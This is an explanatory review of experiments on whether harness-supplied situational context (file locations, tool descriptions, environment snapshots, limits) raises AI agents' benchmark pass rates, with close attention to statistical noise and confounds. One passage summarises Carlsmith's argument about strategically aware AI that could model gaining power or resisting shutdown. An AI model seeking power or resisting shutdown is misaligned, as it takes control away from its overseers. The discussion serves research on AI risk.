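# Evidence that situational context improves AI agent task performance

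## What situational context is and how its value can be measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or calling a tool, and reading each result before choosing the next action. Businesses use agents to write and fix software, answer customers and do office work. A program called the harness builds the model's prompt, provides its tools, runs the actions it chooses and controls when the run ends. Situational context is information about the model's own circumstances that developers can supply through the harness, such as which machine it is working on, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, and how much time or money is left.

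Most developers routinely give agents some situational context. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent, which is only about 100 lines long, includes operating system details in its prompt. Mistral Vibe adds the project's recent change history, and Pi adds the date and working directory. Common practice doesn't show that this context helps. An agent can often find such details itself with a command or two, so the value of supplying them should be measured by how many more tasks it completes as a result.

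### One coding task from prompt to final test

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in public Python projects. One task is to fix a small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The username box on Django's login form used to have an HTML attribute, maxlength, that stops a visitor from typing more than a set number of characters. The attribute disappeared after an earlier code change.

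EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a documentation page for a testing tool, shows what an agent gets. The bug report is a few lines long, names the form and the missing attribute, and links to two discussions. The agent's only tool is bash, which runs commands, and the tool's description includes a default time limit of 60 seconds per command. Django's code is in the /testbed directory of an isolated container. To submit its work, the agent must print a fixed phrase followed by its changes. The harness stops the agent after 250 steps, a limit that appears in neither the bug report nor the tool description.

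The bug report does not name the file that needs editing. An agent would normally search the code for the form's name, find it in forms.py, and read the lines that build the form. Those lines set a maximum length on the username field but never pass it to the code that produces the HTML. The Django developers fixed the bug by changing a few lines in that one file. A careful agent will also work out how to run Django's tests so that it can check its fix before submitting it.

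To complete the task, the agent's repair must pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. For this bug, two tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and 77 tests that passed before must still pass. A repair that fails any of these tests gets no credit. An agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it completes in this way.

The agent needs both the location of forms.py and the submission phrase. It can find the file in seconds, but it can't find the phrase by searching Django's code.

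### Four kinds of situational context

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The machine, files and software the agent works with | The code is in /testbed |
| Tools | What each tool does, how to call it, how it fails | bash returns a command's combined output |
| Rules and permissions | What the agent may do, and when it must ask first | Which folders it may write to |
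| Limits | The time, money, steps or memory available | 250 steps |

Commercial agents get much more context than the Django example suggests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex receives before the user's first request. Codex first gets tool definitions, then a message about the sandbox that covers file permissions, network access, writable folders and when to ask the user for approval. It then gets any instructions that the user keeps in files, followed by the current directory and the type of command shell. If the permissions or the directory change partway through, Codex adds a message with the new details. Bolin mentions a timeout for single commands but no overall budget.

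A prompt also contains other kinds of material, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one kind to another. Task knowledge is information about the problem itself, such as what the maxlength attribute does in a browser. Procedural instructions prescribe a way of working, such as running the tests before submitting. An added capability, such as a web-search tool, lets the agent do something it could not do before. These kinds are hard to separate in practice. A tool is a capability and its description is situational context, but developers usually provide the two together. The instruction files that Codex reads may contain a fact about the project in one line and an order in the next.

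### Prompts, training and self-recognition

An agent may also have information that isn't in its prompt, because the model learned it in training. Django is famous enough that a model may be able to locate forms.py, and even produce the repair, before reading anything. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, some of the original fixes came back from memory when OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Telling such a model which file to edit would not change its performance, so an experimenter would measure the value of that context as zero. This result might not hold for a company's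 private code.

Knowing facts about one's situation is different from recognising that they apply to oneself. Safety researchers call the second ability situational awareness. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) count a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and holds this as knowledge about itself. In an example they borrow from philosophy, Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns facts about the actor without learning that he is the actor. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark for this kind of ability, built by Laine and colleagues, with over 13,000 questions in seven categories.

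Harnesses often describe a model's situation in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to infer it. Barbaste and colleagues found that one version of the Codex prompt opens by naming the model and the program it is running in. Most experiments on agents likewise vary facts in the prompt, so they give only indirect evidence of whether a model can work out its situation without help.

The value of situational context matters beyond engineering. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about AI systems that make plans and have "strategic awareness", meaning that they model the world well enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could explain, roughly as well as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off. Carlsmith argues that people would build such systems mainly because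 they would be useful. Understanding what is going on, dealing with other agents and finding ways to reach a goal all help with work that people will pay for, so developers have an incentive to build systems that can do these things even if nobody wants strategic awareness for its own sake.

Carlsmith is cautious about this argument. He thinks that claims that AI will need an ability because humans use it for a task have a poor track record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little big-picture understanding. A set of narrow systems, none of them strategically aware, might together do a chief executive's planning. He would find it a substantial comfort if strategically aware systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

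Experiments on working directories and time budgets test a much weaker claim, that an agent does better when it knows its circumstances. A large effect would support the first step of Carlsmith's argument. But knowing its circumstances falls far short of strategic awareness, since an agent can know that it is in a sandbox without understanding what it could gain from power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) nevertheless pairs strategic awareness with situational awareness in its own version of the argument.

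### The value of a fact

The value of a piece of information is the pass rate with it minus the pass rate without it:

V = P(with) − P(without)

Because the agent in the second condition keeps all its tools and can look for the fact, the comparison measures the value of being told the fact separately from the fact's importance.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Let *p* be the pass rate of an agent that has the fact from the start, and *r* the pass rate of one that never learns it. Let *q* be the chance that an uninformed agent finds the fact by exploring, and *c* the loss in pass rate from the time and steps that the search uses up. The uninformed agent then passes at a rate of *q*(*p* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*r*, and subtracting this from *p* gives

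V = (1 − *q*)(*p* − *r*) + *qc*

Suppose the informed agent passes 60% of tasks, and the fact is essential, so *r* is zero. If an uninformed agent finds the fact 95% of the time and the search lowers its pass rate by one point, V is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 1, or about four percentage points. If the agent can never find the fact, as with the submission phrase, V is the full 60, even though both facts are equally necessary. If the first fact were even easier to find and the search lowered the pass rate by less, V would drop to almost zero, which is roughly the case for forms.py.

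A study that finds no effect has not shown that the information was irrelevant, because the agent may have needed it and found it on its own. The result also depends on the limits set for the agent. A search that is trivial with 250 steps may cause the agent to fail the task with ten. Pass rate also doesn't measure efficiency, so a fact that saves an agent a dozen commands on every task can have a V of zero and still be worth supplying. Supplying information can also make agents more expensive to run without improving their results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that files describing a code project to agents did not generally raise success and added over 20% to the cost of running them.

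V also depends on the model and the tasks, and models change quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If better models are also better at exploring, *q* rises, and a fact that was worth ten points to an older model may be worth one or two to its successor. V can also be negative if the information is wrong or draws the agent away from the task, a case the algebra above does not cover.

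### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose an agent passes 50 tasks out of 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, so that the score is only an estimate of the agent's true pass rate. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays. For pass-or-fail scores it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05

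or five percentage points. Now compare two independent runs, one with the information and one without. Both scores wobble, and the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), about seven points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, close to 14 points. A jump from 50% to 60% looks impressive in a chart and could easily be luck.

A paired comparison, which gives both versions of the agent the same tasks and compares the results task by task, makes the estimated gain much more precise. Only tasks that one version passes and the other fails contribute to the difference. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, adding situational context turns ten failures into passes and four passes into failures. The gain is six points, with a standard error of about 3.7 points instead of the seven expected without pairing. The 95% interval still runs from roughly −1 to +13 points.

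Adding tasks also reduces the standard error, but slowly, since halving it takes four times as many tasks. Pairing does not make up for a very small sample either. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) used a sound design, running every task under three conditions, three times each, with two different agents, but its initial batch had 12 tasks.

Running the same tasks again and averaging the results reduces a different part of the noise, which comes from the agent's own randomness. In one of Miller's examples, a second run of each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. No number of reruns can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

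Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this randomness in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and one agent's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not make the runs identical. The researchers conclude that published improvements of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

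### Five tests of the evidence

Apart from noise, how far a reported gain can be trusted depends on whether the researchers changed only the information, whether they tuned the system on the tasks they used to score it, how many tasks there were, who ran the study, and whether the information was accurate.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case because it is so detailed. In the study, one agent rewrote another agent's harness over ten rounds, starting from a single command-line tool. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

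The final harness differed from the original in much more than information. It had new tools, a store of written lessons, extra code that runs at set moments, and a longer system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the prompt). To separate the effects of these changes, Lin and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component at a time. The written lessons alone brought the original harness to 75.3%, the tools alone brought it to 73.0%, and the new system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. The lessons come closest to pure information, though several of them are advice on how to work. The main tool is a 1,364-line program that displays hints from nearby files next to each command, so it adds both a capability and information. The value of situational context therefore can't be determined from these scores.

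The tuning is a bigger problem, because the rounds of rewriting used the same 89 tasks as the final score, and Lin and colleagues reported the best round. The highest of ten noisy scores will tend to overstate performance even if no round was truly better than another. When they moved the finished harness to SWE-bench Verified without further changes, the pass rate went from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The harness raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks used to tune it. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the same benchmark into 36 tasks for development and 53 that the system doesn't use until the end, though the standard error on those 53 is nearly seven points.

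A gain of 7.3 points on 89 tasks is six or seven tasks. The simple formula for two independent runs gives that difference a standard error of 6.6 points. Lin and colleagues ran each task at least twice and used the same tasks throughout, so the real figure is lower, but not negligible. A large task count can also make a result look more precise than it is. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 231 come from Django, and tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together. When Miller allowed for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled. Reported errors are also often too small. According to work by Messing, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), typical evaluation software understates them by 40 to 60%.

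The strength of a result as evidence depends partly on who ran the study. Lin and colleagues were testing their own method, as most researchers do. People put more effort into the version they hope will win, and they are slower to publish when it loses. A company that sells the product has an even stronger motive to favor it, and may publish a single percentage without describing the tasks behind it. Such a report is still evidence, but weaker than a result from a team with no stake in it.

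Accuracy is the easiest of the five to overlook because readers tend to assume it. Barbaste and colleagues found an inaccurate tool description in OpenCode, a popular coding agent. According to the description, the editing tool returns an error if the agent edits a file it has not read, but the source code contains no such check. An agent that relies on this description wastes an occasional step, which does little harm, but a wrong path or an outdated test command could make it fail the task. If a study supplies inaccurate information and finds no gain, the result is not evidence against the value of accurate information.

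## SWE-agent and the design of agent-computer interfaces

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University introduced a harness of the same name for fixing bugs in real software projects. They treated language models as a new kind of computer user that needs software designed for it. Human programmers work in editors that underline mistakes and jump to the right line at a click. Most agents of the time had only a Linux shell, a text window for typing commands such as ls to list files or grep to search them. The researchers built a replacement that they called an agent-computer interface (ACI). The term covers the commands an agent can use and the format of the computer's responses.

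The experiment tested GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of early 2024, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. The best setup solved fewer than one in five. Though dated, the experiment is relevant here because Yang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the interface one at a time, and several of those parts give the agent information about its own situation.

### What the agent sees

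In one of the paper's examples, the bug is near line 404 of diophantine.py, a 3,093-line file. In a plain shell, the usual command for reading a file prints all of it. SWE-agent's viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. It prints the file's path and total length at the top, numbers every line, and shows how many lines are hidden above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a line number.

To change the code, the agent gives the first and last line numbers of the passage to replace, along with the new text. The viewer displays line numbers, so the agent doesn't have to calculate them. A linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, then checks the edited file for syntax errors, bad indentation and undefined names. If the edit passes, the viewer shows the new version. If it fails, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the agent the error, the rejected version and the current code.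 During development, Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message, and agents repeated the same faulty command more often when they couldn't see the rejected version.

Three search commands find files by name or look for a term in a file or folder, and return a short summary of the matches. If there are more than 50 matches, the agent gets only a suggestion to search for something more specific.

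Among the smaller features, the command prompt always displays the open file and the current directory. When a command prints nothing, SWE-agent adds a message that it ran successfully and produced no output, because models of that period often treated silence as a sign that the command had never run. To shorten the agent's record of its own work, the harness keeps the last five responses from the computer in full and reduces each older one to a single line. The prompt also includes the complete record of a successful bug fix as a demonstration.

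The line counts, open file, directory and no-output message are information about the environment, and the command documentation is information about tools. The edit command is closer to an added capability, though the agent could still make any edit with its ordinary shell.

### The gain over a plain shell

SWE-agent solved 54 of the 300 tasks (18.0%). An agent with the same model but only a shell solved 33 (11.0%), and 22 (7.3%) when it was not given a demonstration.

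The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points, and its results section reports a 64% relative increase. The abstract gives neither figure, only SWE-agent's 12.5% on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks. The 64% increase is from 11.0% to 18.0%. The 10.7-point gain is from 7.3% to 18.0%, but only the agent that scored 18.0% had a demonstration. Later work has repeated the 10.7-point figure, including *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026). In a fair comparison, the gain is 7.0 points if both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 if neither does.

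If the two runs are treated as independent, a gap of seven points on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 13. Pairing the results task by task would probably narrow the interval. Yang and colleagues ran the full system six times, and its score varied little, from 17.3% to 18.7%. The set of tasks it solved varied much more, with about 54 solved in each run and 98 solved at least once across the six runs.

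The researchers designed the interface on a separate set of development tasks, which is a strength of the study. However, they put more effort into SWE-agent, which they refined by reading through its failures, than into the shell agent, which they adapted from earlier work. They also ran the shell comparison with only one model, the one for which they had designed the interface. Claude 3 Opus scored 13.0% with SWE-agent but was not tested with the shell agent.

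### What each change did

Each row below the first changes one part of the full system.

| Version | Pass rate | Tasks solved | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18.0% | 54 | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 | Mainly what it can do; it also loses the view of the result |
| No syntax check | 15.0% | 45 | Both: no error report, and faulty edits stay in the file |
| Search results one by one | 12.0% | 36 | Both: how results appear and how it moves through them |
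| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 | Mainly what it can do |
| 30-line window | 14.3% | 43 | What it knows: less of the file at a time |
| Whole file shown | 12.7% | 38 | What it knows: more of the file at a time |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | 45 | What it knows: more of its own past |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 | What it knows: no worked example |

Without the edit command, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks, the largest drop from any single change. It had to rewrite whole files or use sed, a shell tool that handles multi-line changes badly, and neither method shows the edited file afterwards. Its success rate fell to 10.3%, slightly below the 11.0% it achieved with the plain shell, so this one change eliminated the interface's whole advantage. The drops in the table add up to far more than the seven-point gain over the plain shell, which means that the parts depend on each other and the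 gain can't be divided among them by subtraction.

The last four rows, where only the text shown to the agent changes, give a rough estimate of how much of the interface's benefit is informational. In two of them the agent gets less text. It solved 11 fewer tasks with the smaller window and five fewer without the demonstration. A demonstration mostly teaches a way of working, so the window is the best measure of situational context. But the agent could still scroll to whatever the smaller window left out, so the 3.7-point drop reflects the effect of having to look for information. If one treats the runs as independent, that drop is only slightly more than one standard error, and the drops for the demonstration, the search commands, the syntax check and the history are no larger than one standard error.

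Yang and colleagues did not separately remove the line counts, the display of the open file or the no-output message, so there are no scores for the purest examples of situational context. The syntax check both reports an error and blocks the edit. They did not test a version that reported the error but let the edit stand, which would have shown how much the information alone helped.

The researchers' analysis of failures suggests that the interface mainly compensated for the agent's editing mistakes. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort SWE-agent's failures on the 300 tasks. In about 23% of them, the agent never recovered from failed edits. In 52%, it wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow,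 and knowing more about its files and tools would not obviously have helped.

### When more information lowered the score

Agents solved 16 fewer tasks when they were shown the whole file, and nine fewer when the full history was kept. The one-by-one search also gave them more to read, since each match came with the lines around it. Agents tended to step through every match until they had used up their budget or their context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. They did worse with this search tool than without one.

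There are several possible reasons. Every run had a spending cap of $4, and longer text costs more to process. Irrelevant code may also distract a model. A full history also contains outdated information, such as the old contents of a file the agent has since edited. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and only distraction would support the idea that accurate information can do harm even when it fits within the budget.

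The effect also varied by model. To choose their settings, Yang and colleagues ran 37 development tasks five times under each configuration. With GPT-4 Turbo, a 100-line window beat a 200-line window in all four comparisons, in one case by 15.1% to 10.8%, and the shortened history beat the full one in all four. With Claude 3 Opus, neither choice made a consistent difference.

A larger and newer experiment suggests that the main problem with long histories is that they overflow the context window. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four open models on SWE-bench Verified with different limits on the window. When the window was full, their harness either trimmed old material or let the run fail. Trimming raised the average pass rate by 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but by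 2.7 points with 128,000. Between those two sizes, the share of untrimmed runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. Some versions of the harness also had a tool for retrieving trimmed text. In more than half of those settings the models never used it, and it did not improve accuracy over trimming alone.

By the formula for V, showing GPT-4 Turbo a whole file had negative value. The agent did better when it saw a small part of the file, with a count of the hidden lines and an easy way to see more.

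### Agent S and the desktop

Agents that operate ordinary desktop programs have a harder time perceiving their surroundings. They get a screenshot, and models in 2024 could often describe a button but not locate it exactly. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with an interface that uses the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen elements that operating systems keep for tools such as screen readers. The interface numbers each element and uses text recognition to add any text in the screenshot that is missing from the list. The agent can then click element 41 without working out its coordinates. The interface allows only one simple action at a time, so the agent sees the result of each.

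Agent S also has a retrieval system that searches the web and looks up summaries of the agent's earlier attempts at similar tasks. Agashe and colleagues tested Agent S's parts with GPT-4o on 65 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.77% | 7 |
| Interface alone | 12.31% | 8 |
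| Retrieval alone | 12.31% | 8 |
| Interface and retrieval | 20.00% | 13 |
| Full system, with a planning component | 26.15% | 17 |

Agashe and colleagues conclude that the interface helps an agent use experience, because the two together gained six tasks while each alone gained one. This is plausible, since advice about which menu to open is of little use to an agent that can't click on the menu. But the combined gain is only four tasks more than the sum of the separate gains, and the standard error of that excess is about 8.5 points, or between five and six tasks, if the runs are treated as independent. The one-task gain from the interface alone isn't evidence of an effect either.

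Retrieval in Agent S supplies mostly task knowledge and procedures, not facts about the agent's situation. The memories also came partly from practice tasks that a model had invented for the same starting environments as the test tasks, which may have inflated the result. The full system raised the success rate over its baseline from 11.2% to 20.6% across all 369 OSWorld tasks, and from 13.3% to 18.2% on a Windows benchmark to which the team had not adapted it. Because those comparisons change all the components at once, they do not isolate the effect of retrieval.

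### Bash-only agents with newer models

In 2025 the SWE-agent developers returned to the shell with mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only bash, without a file viewer, edit command or syntax check. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (2026), each command runs independently and the model receives its full history unaltered. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 70% Anthropic had reported using its own unpublished harness. The developers now report a score of over 74% and say that much of the special interface from 2024 is no longer necessary.

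The SWE-bench team has since made mini-SWE-agent its standard tool for comparing models, to keep differences between harnesses from affecting the results. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new scores from this setup because the AI companies had not produced them themselves. But even this minimal setup has an interface, and the SWE-bench team warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable because version 1 extracts commands from the model's written reply, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format.

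Models that score high with bash alone might score higher still with better tools, so their scores do not show that the interface advantage has shrunk. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly, but any of the three changes could be responsible. Measuring the interface's effect requires comparing the same model with and without the extra tools, and several teams published such comparisons in 2026.

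Fan and colleagues gave each of four models either bash alone or bash with dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files. The tools included an automatic check of edited Python files, much like SWE-agent's. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full tool set | Bash only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
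| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

Within the Nemotron family, the tools' advantage disappears as the models get larger. The largest model scored 3.6 points higher without them, at less than half the cost. Fan and colleagues found that difference statistically significant, but it is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between repeated runs of a single configuration. The Mistral model is a clear exception to the trend. It scored 23 points lower with bash alone, and a third of its runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, however, it did slightly better with bash alone.

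The smallest model kept calling tools that it had learned to use in training but that the bash-only harness did not offer. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended this way. The harness had given it a list of the available tools, so a lack of information doesn't explain its losses.

SWE-agent gave the model new commands and new information at the same time. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the information and possible actions constant and vary only how the model accessed them. They compared six setups with three models on 65 bug fixes, with ten attempts each, for a total of 11,700 runs. One setup added simple commands for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files, all of which have direct bash equivalents. Solve rates were broadly similar across all six setups. The tasks came from SWE-bench Live, which was designed to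 limit the chance that models had seen the answers in training, so memorised fixes are unlikely to explain the similarity.

The simple commands did make agents more consistent. Xu and colleagues measured how often nine attempts at the same task would all succeed. That figure rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, the weakest of the three models, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely reason is that the simple commands reduced errors in handling files and commands, the weakness SWE-agent was built to address. With bash alone, the Qwen model averaged 3.1 of these errors per run, and the extra commands cut its broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19. Sonnet 4.5 averaged only about half an error per run with bash alone, so there were few errors to prevent.

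Another setup let agents search the code with plain-language questions. Agents then opened over 11% more of the relevant files, but their solve rates stayed about the same. At least for these models, whether an agent succeeded did not depend on seeing more of the relevant code.

Commercial agents show the same pattern. Yang, Yu and Desell ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 100 SWE-bench tasks and a set of computing tasks, giving each agent its normal tools, bash with read-only browsing tools, or a single tool for running code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. Costs varied more, from 25% lower with the code tool to 14% higher, though the increase was not statistically significant. Yang, Yu and Desell call SWE-agent's conclusion "partly stale". The finding may extend beyond programming, since *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found no detectable gain from adding specialised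 tools to bash on office tasks.

The interface advantage has shrunk to roughly nothing for models that are good at using a shell, but it remains large for some that are not. The formula for V suggests why. A capable model can print lines 390 to 420 of a file, with numbers, in a single command, and it almost always finds what the viewer would have shown it with very little effort. Bash-only agents still get a description of their tool and their task, and mini-SWE-agent's prompt includes details of the operating system. No team in this group removed that information, so these experiments don't show that a capable model can do without situational context altogether.

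### Agent S4 and interfaces that agents build

The strongest recent claim on the other side comes from Simular, the company behind Agent S. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes Agent S4, a system in which agents write their own interfaces. It reports that success on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of 169 tasks in scientific programs, rose from 41.4% to 58.6% with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B.

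The system works in cycles. An agent attempts a set of invented practice tasks. A second agent reads the records, without being told which attempts succeeded, and writes or revises a repository of small programs with notes on when to use them. The first agent then tries again with the new repository. Performance on fifteen real benchmark tasks, which the second agent never sees, determines which versions to develop further. After 30 new versions, the researchers select one for the final test.

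The 41.4% belongs to Qwen CUA, a different agent that runs on the same model and works mainly through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Agent S4's agent can write and run Python code directly and starts with a repository of 15 functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repository. The paper's other results make it possible to separate the effects of some of these differences.

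| Setup, all with Qwen3.8-27B | ScienceBoard, 169 tasks | OSWorld V2, 108 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-based agent | 70 (41.4%) | 6 (5.6%) |
| Code-running agent, no repository | not reported | 17 (15.7%) |
| With the starting repository | 93 (55.0%) | 21 (19.4%) |
| With the evolved repository | 99 (58.6%) | 23 (21.3%) |

On ScienceBoard, switching to a code-running agent with the starting repository accounted for 23 of the 29 additional tasks solved, and the interfaces built from experience accounted for the other six. That gain of six tasks out of 169 is smaller than its standard error for independent runs, and the final score includes the 15 tasks used to select the repository. On OSWorld V2, a harder successor to OSWorld, the best of three versions of the method solved two more tasks than the starting repository, and the other two versions matched it. One of those two raised the average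 score for partly completed tasks from 44.9% to 51.1%, so the evolved interfaces may help more than the count of finished tasks suggests.

The six tasks on ScienceBoard do not measure the effect of information either, because the repository gained new capabilities. It grew from 15 functions to 64, and the additions include commands for controlling a molecular viewer and a calculator that evaluates many expressions in one call. The written notes are closer to situational context, but Agashe and colleagues did not test them separately from the programs.

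One of their desktop examples, collecting receipts and matching card charges for an expense claim, shows how closely the two are connected. The screen-based agent opens emails one at a time, deals with five download warnings, and scrolls through the card account eight times to find a single charge. The agent with the evolved repository requests the mailbox and bank records as text through the logged-in browser session. It learns the same facts in far fewer steps, but only because it has a new way to request them. The largest measured gain on OSWorld V2, from six tasks to 17, came before the agent had any repository, when it became able to run code. mini-SWE-agent has had that ability from the start.

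## Environment snapshots on Terminal-Bench

An agent that starts work in an unfamiliar Linux container usually spends its first few commands listing files, checking for Python and finding out whether it can install packages. A harness can run the same commands before it calls the model and put the results in the first prompt as a snapshot of the environment. Running the same harness with and without the snapshot would measure its value. The closest experiment to this used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 89 command-line tasks that Lin and colleagues used to tune their harness.

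*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presented the benchmark as a harder and better-checked successor to a version from earlier that year. Each task has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Tasks include repairing a corrupted Git repository, building a ray tracer and recovering a database (*No More, No Less*, 2026). The agent can use any method, because the tests examine only the final state of the container. Facts about the machine ought to be more useful here than on SWE-bench, where agents always work on an existing Python project, because a Terminal-Bench agent may need a C compiler for one task and a machine-learning library for the next.

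According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), entries on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard must attempt every task five times and may not change the tasks' limits on time, processors, memory or storage.

### Six failed rounds and a snapshot

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads the source code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses and writes a new one. A separate program scores the new harness and stores the results for the next round. On Terminal-Bench, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. The search started from Terminus 2, the benchmark's own reference harness, and Terminus-KIRA, a stronger public harness derived from it.

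The first six rounds all scored below the starting score of 64.4%. In round one the searching agent removed stray markers from command output, added a way to break out of loops, and rewrote the prompt to tell the working agent to clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9%. In round two it kept the new prompt but removed a step in which the working agent had to confirm twice that it had finished, and the score was 57.8%. In round three the searching agent suspected that the clean-up instruction led agents to delete files they still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the other fixes from round one, and got 63.3%. In rounds four to six it made further changes to the prompt, the finishing step and the handling of slow commands.

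In round seven it changed none of that and instead added information before the first step. The resulting harness was the best of the run up to that point, and its main new feature was the snapshot. A single shell command collects the working directory, up to 20 entries from the /app folder, the installed versions of Python, Node, Java, Rust, Go and the C and C++ compilers, the available package managers, and the amount of memory. The command has a 15-second limit, and if it fails, the harness continues without the snapshot. The addition is about 80 lines of code.

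The scores logged during the search are less reliable than they look. Lee and colleagues say the search used all 89 tasks, but the four scores in the log correspond exactly to 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes out of 90 attempts, and between one and five full passes through 89 tasks could not produce them. The search may have used repeated attempts at a smaller, harder set of tasks. That would also explain why Terminus-KIRA scores 64.4% in the log but 74.7% in the final comparison, which the paper does not explain. With 90 attempts per run, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about seven percentage points, so the drops of five and six successes blamed on the clean-up prompt could have been due to chance.

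### A gain of two to four tasks

Lee and colleagues report these final pass rates. The last column converts the difference into tasks.

| Model | Terminus-KIRA | With the snapshot | Difference | Tasks out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 1.7 points | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% | 3.9 points | 3.5 |

For single runs, the formula for two independent scores gives standard errors of 6.4 and 7.2 points for the differences between harnesses. If both harnesses attempted every task five times, as the leaderboard requires, the agents' randomness would contribute at most about three points to each difference. The gain with Opus is well below that, and the gain with Haiku is only slightly above it. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the top score on the current revision of these tasks as 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points, for GPT-6 Astra in September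 2026. That margin is as large as the gain with Opus.

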